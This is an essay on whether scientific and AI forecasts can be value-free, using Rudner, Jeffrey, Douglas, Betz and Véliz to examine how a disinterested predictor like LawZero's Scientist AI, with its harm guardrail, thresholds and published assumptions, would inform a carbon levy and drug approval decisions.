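The levy is harder because its costs and benefits fall on different people. In an invented country, the government returns the levy's revenue to households as a rebate. Eight million urban households each gain €100 a year, and two million rural households, who drive more, each lose €600. The net cost to households is €400 million a year. If the levy meets its emissions target, it also brings cleaner air and less climate damage, together worth €1 billion a year. For simplicity, assume it brings neither if it misses the target.

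| How parliament counts gains and losses | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Every euro counts equally | 40% |
| A euro lost by a rural household counts as €1.25 | 70% |
| Only the tenth of the €1 billion that stays in the country counts | No chance is high enough |

The evaluator's earlier answer of 46% favors the levy in the first row and counts against it in the others. Members of parliament could agree on any figure between 40% and 70% and still disagree about the levy, so a more accurate forecast might not settle the question.

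Changing the policy might work better. If each urban household paid €50 a year instead of gaining €100, the government could compensate rural households in full. The net cost would still be €400 million, but the threshold in each of the first two rows would be a 40% chance. Members who disagreed about rural losses could then agree to support the levy at a probability of 46%.

### Whether scientists can leave values to others

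Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such judgements to other people. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that they can't. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, even the usual 5% significance level is a value judgement, because it reflects how much risk of error scientists will accept.

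Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys, so the doctor needs to be more confident than the vet. Scientists who accept or reject the batch on everyone's behalf can't serve both, because a standard strict enough for the doctor would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should instead give both the same probability and let each decide.

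LawZero's predictor would do roughly what Jeffrey recommends, and the same 50% estimate can be used for both groups of lung patients. But Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He still considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

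Jeffrey seems right about a predictor's answer, since a network can output 60% without accepting any hypothesis. But Rudner seems right about the decision to release that answer, because the network only approximates the posterior, and somebody has to decide how much computing power to use before the approximation is good enough. Bengio and colleagues propose conservative margins to allow for this error. How conservative they should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and most people would want a wider margin for a vaccine than for belt buckles.

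Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must report their results. For example, if a ministry's template allows only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, someone has to decide which describes a probability of 65%.

### Values in the data

Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values enter research long before anyone has a probability to report. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and kept a fourth group as a control. They examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. One of these reviews, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality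 standards in Maine.

A pathologist who is unsure about a slide risks either missing a tumour or reporting one that isn't there. Missing tumours makes dioxin look safer and leads to weaker regulation, while reporting false ones leads to regulation that is stricter than necessary. Suppose 20 of 100 exposed rats and 10 of 100 unexposed rats clearly have tumours, and another 20 exposed and 5 unexposed rats have doubtful slides. The difference between the groups is 10 percentage points if the pathologist ignores the doubtful slides and 25 if the pathologist counts them all as tumours.

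A predictor that receives only one pathologist's totals can't determine how many slides were doubtful. LawZero's contextualization could help. If the pipeline recorded that a named pathologist classified slide 14 as cancerous, and included the later reviews, the predictor could treat the rat's actual condition as a latent statement. If the pipeline instead recorded the first classification as a measurement, its predictions would reflect that pathologist's view of which mistake was worse.

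Scientists can't always express such doubts as numbers. Douglas gives the example of studies that rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody knows the error rate well. She adds that any estimate of the uncertainty may be wrong, so someone must still judge whether the estimate is good enough.

Douglas thinks that values can affect how much evidence we require but can never replace evidence. She calls this "detached objectivity", and a predictor with no stake in the answer could have it even if its data contained many value judgements.

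### How far hedging can go

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can avoid these choices by making their uncertainty explicit. In the dioxin case, they could report a result for each reasonable reading of the slides. If that still claimed too much, they could say only what follows from certain assumptions, or that an outcome is possible. Betz thinks they can always weaken a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns.

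He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. He argues for value-free advice on democratic grounds, because elected institutions should set a society's goals and experts who build their own values into their findings take over part of that role.

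Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't think uncertainty always has to be expressed as a probability. A precise 46% for the levy may suggest more knowledge than anyone has, since it assumes a 25% chance that overlapping policies or fear of repeal will weaken the levy. It would be safer to report about 60% if neither weakens it and 2% if either does. Parliament can then make its own judgement about repeal, which it understands better than most forecasters.

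But hedging can make an answer useless. "It is possible that the drug works" is almost always true but doesn't help a doctor. Betz acknowledges the worry that governments might ignore very nuanced advice, though he says the critics who raise it offer no detailed evidence.

Someone also has to decide when a hedged claim is secure enough to report. Betz requires it to be beyond reasonable doubt, but that standard also reflects a value judgment about which errors are worse. Douglas notes that courts try hard to avoid convicting innocent people, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Hedging therefore reduces the influence of advisers' values without removing it. Betz himself treats value-free advice as an ideal to approach, because scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty.

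Betz points out that Douglas has also recommended stating results conditionally on value assumptions. The two disagree about whether science can be free of values, but a ministry can follow both by asking for a separate answer under each disputed assumption.

### Who chooses the prior, the data and the questions

LawZero's safety argument assumes that whoever sets the prior and assembles the data has no ulterior motive, but honest people can still make different choices. Good (1950) writes in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that judgement is most conspicuously needed for the initial probabilities of hypotheses, and that such judgements should have a recognised place from the start. In the earlier phase 2 example, a positive trial gave a 47% chance that the drug works if 10% of such drugs work, and a 77% chance if 30% do. With a threshold of 60%, the choice between these base rates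 determines whether patients with mild disease get the drug.

The data depend on what earlier researchers and funders thought worth studying. If a disease mainly affects poor countries, its drugs may have had only one small trial each, so the predictor's answers will stay close to the base rate. A health service with a 60% threshold might then reject many of these drugs because nobody paid to test them properly. This could happen even though the predictor has no stake in the outcome, and even if all its probabilities are well calibrated.

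The choice of questions matters just as much. A ministry that asks only about emissions won't learn about rural incomes. Fornasiere and colleagues write that human science is "rightly situated", meaning that the questions and interests of human life shape it. They cite Donna Haraway, Helen Longino and Roger Pielke Jr., who argue that acknowledging one's position makes an inquiry more objective. Fornasiere and colleagues want a disinterested machine partly because they aren't yet sure that AI can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests. If the machine has no interests, people have to choose the questions, and rural drivers and lung patients should be able to submit their own.

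### When the predictor stays silent

LawZero's guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of some harm by more than a limit, α. Somebody has to set α and decide what counts as harm.

Suppose the harm is that side effects of the lung drug kill at least 100 people, and publishing a favourable answer would raise the chance of this from 2% to 3%. That is an increase of 0.42 in log-odds. The guardrail would release the answer if α allowed the odds of harm to double (0.69), but withhold it if α allowed them to rise by only a quarter (0.22).

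Suppose publishing the answer would also lower, from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least 100 people die for lack of the drug. If the definition of harm covered both kinds of death, and the two disasters could not both happen, the total chance would fall from 12% to 8%. The guardrail would then release the answer under either limit. A definition that covers only side effects would sometimes leave the doctor to treat her patients without an answer that could save lives.

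Bengio also wants the system to decline questions when its interval is too wide, but how wide is too wide depends on the decision. If the threshold for approval is 60%, an interval of 65% to 95% is wide but supports approval, because all of it is above the threshold. A narrower interval of 55% to 65% includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision. The system should therefore usually publish its interval even when it is wide, and let the health service judge whether it is good enough.

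### Forecasts and power

Véliz, in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, calls many predictions "power plays in disguise". She tells the story of Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer killed but let him live after the astrologer predicted that his own death would come three days before the king's.

A predictor without a stake would have no reason to invent such an answer, but the people who commission and publish its answers may well have a stake. For example, a ministry could ask how likely rural drivers are to accept the levy, publish a high figure and use it to make protest look pointless. Véliz recommends asking who benefits if we believe a forecast. We should ask whether the ministry benefits, even if the predictor is impartial.

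Some of her claims go too far. She writes that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what those people will do. But an economist can learn that drivers buy less petrol when the price rises without controlling any of them. She also links ancient Rome's obsession with divination to the fall of the Republic, but that connection is too loose to show that predictions harm democracy.

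Her distinction between forecasts about nature and forecasts about society is more useful, since a published forecast can affect whether the levy survives but not what the drug does to a patient's lungs. Betting can also give people a reason to interfere with how an outcome is reported. According to Véliz, strangers threatened a journalist to make him change his report on a missile strike because they had bet on the outcome in a prediction market. People who had bet on the levy might put similar pressure on the officials who measure emissions.

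A good track record doesn't give an evaluator the authority to decide. Parliament can reasonably adopt a levy with a 30% chance of success if members value the possible benefits highly enough, or reject one with an 80% chance because they think it's unfair.

### How people use a machine's advice

In practice, officials may defer to the system anyway, because they can blame it if its advice is wrong but have no such excuse if they wrongly overrule it. A committee that has seen the system get 50 answers right may also fail to check the next one closely. If that answer is badly wrong, the error may go unnoticed until patients have taken the drug.

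People can also give the machine's answer too much weight by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 30% of such drugs work, and a doctor reads the trials of one and estimates a 60% chance that it works. A predictor given the same trials also produces an estimate of 60%. If she treats its answer as new evidence, she will raise her estimate to 84%, although she has learned nothing new about the drug.

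To guard against both mistakes, each member of a drug committee could write down an estimate and the evidence behind it before seeing the predictor's answer. The committee could then check whether each member's estimate rests on the same trials as the predictor's, and ask anyone who changed their mind what new information persuaded them.

### What to publish with an answer

Anyone affected by a decision should be able to challenge the answer it was based on. A probability alone gives them nothing specific to dispute, so the health service or ministry should publish the following with it.

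| Published with the answer | What a critic could do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, and every other version the ministry tried | Check whether the ministry picked the most favourable one |
| The evidence, and a list of what was left out | Add a missing trial and ask again |
| The base rate and the main weights | Try other values |
| The interval, and the answers under disputed assumptions | See whether the decision depends on a single assumption |
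| B and H, and who chose them | Challenge the threshold without disputing the forecast |
| The system's version, and its record on similar questions | Judge how much trust the answer deserves |
| Any answers the guardrail withheld, or at least how many | Ask an auditor to review them |

The first row matters because a small change to a question can make a large difference to the answer. In the earlier example, the levy had a 46% chance of meeting its target if it covered 70% of emissions and a 62% chance if it covered all of them. A ministry that had asked both questions could quote the higher figure for a levy that exempts farming, and few readers would notice.

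Some of this information will be hard to publish, because trial files contain patients' medical records and a withheld answer may be dangerous to release. An independent auditor could examine this material and report whether the ministry followed its own rules.

Critics also need to be able to run the system. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to the full Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated to prevent misuse, although they hope to offer a safe public version. If only the ministry could use the full system, opponents of the levy could read its assumptions but not test how the answer changes without them. Regulators should therefore give opposition parties, patient groups and manufacturers supervised access to the same version, and let them change the evidence and assumptions and publish the results.
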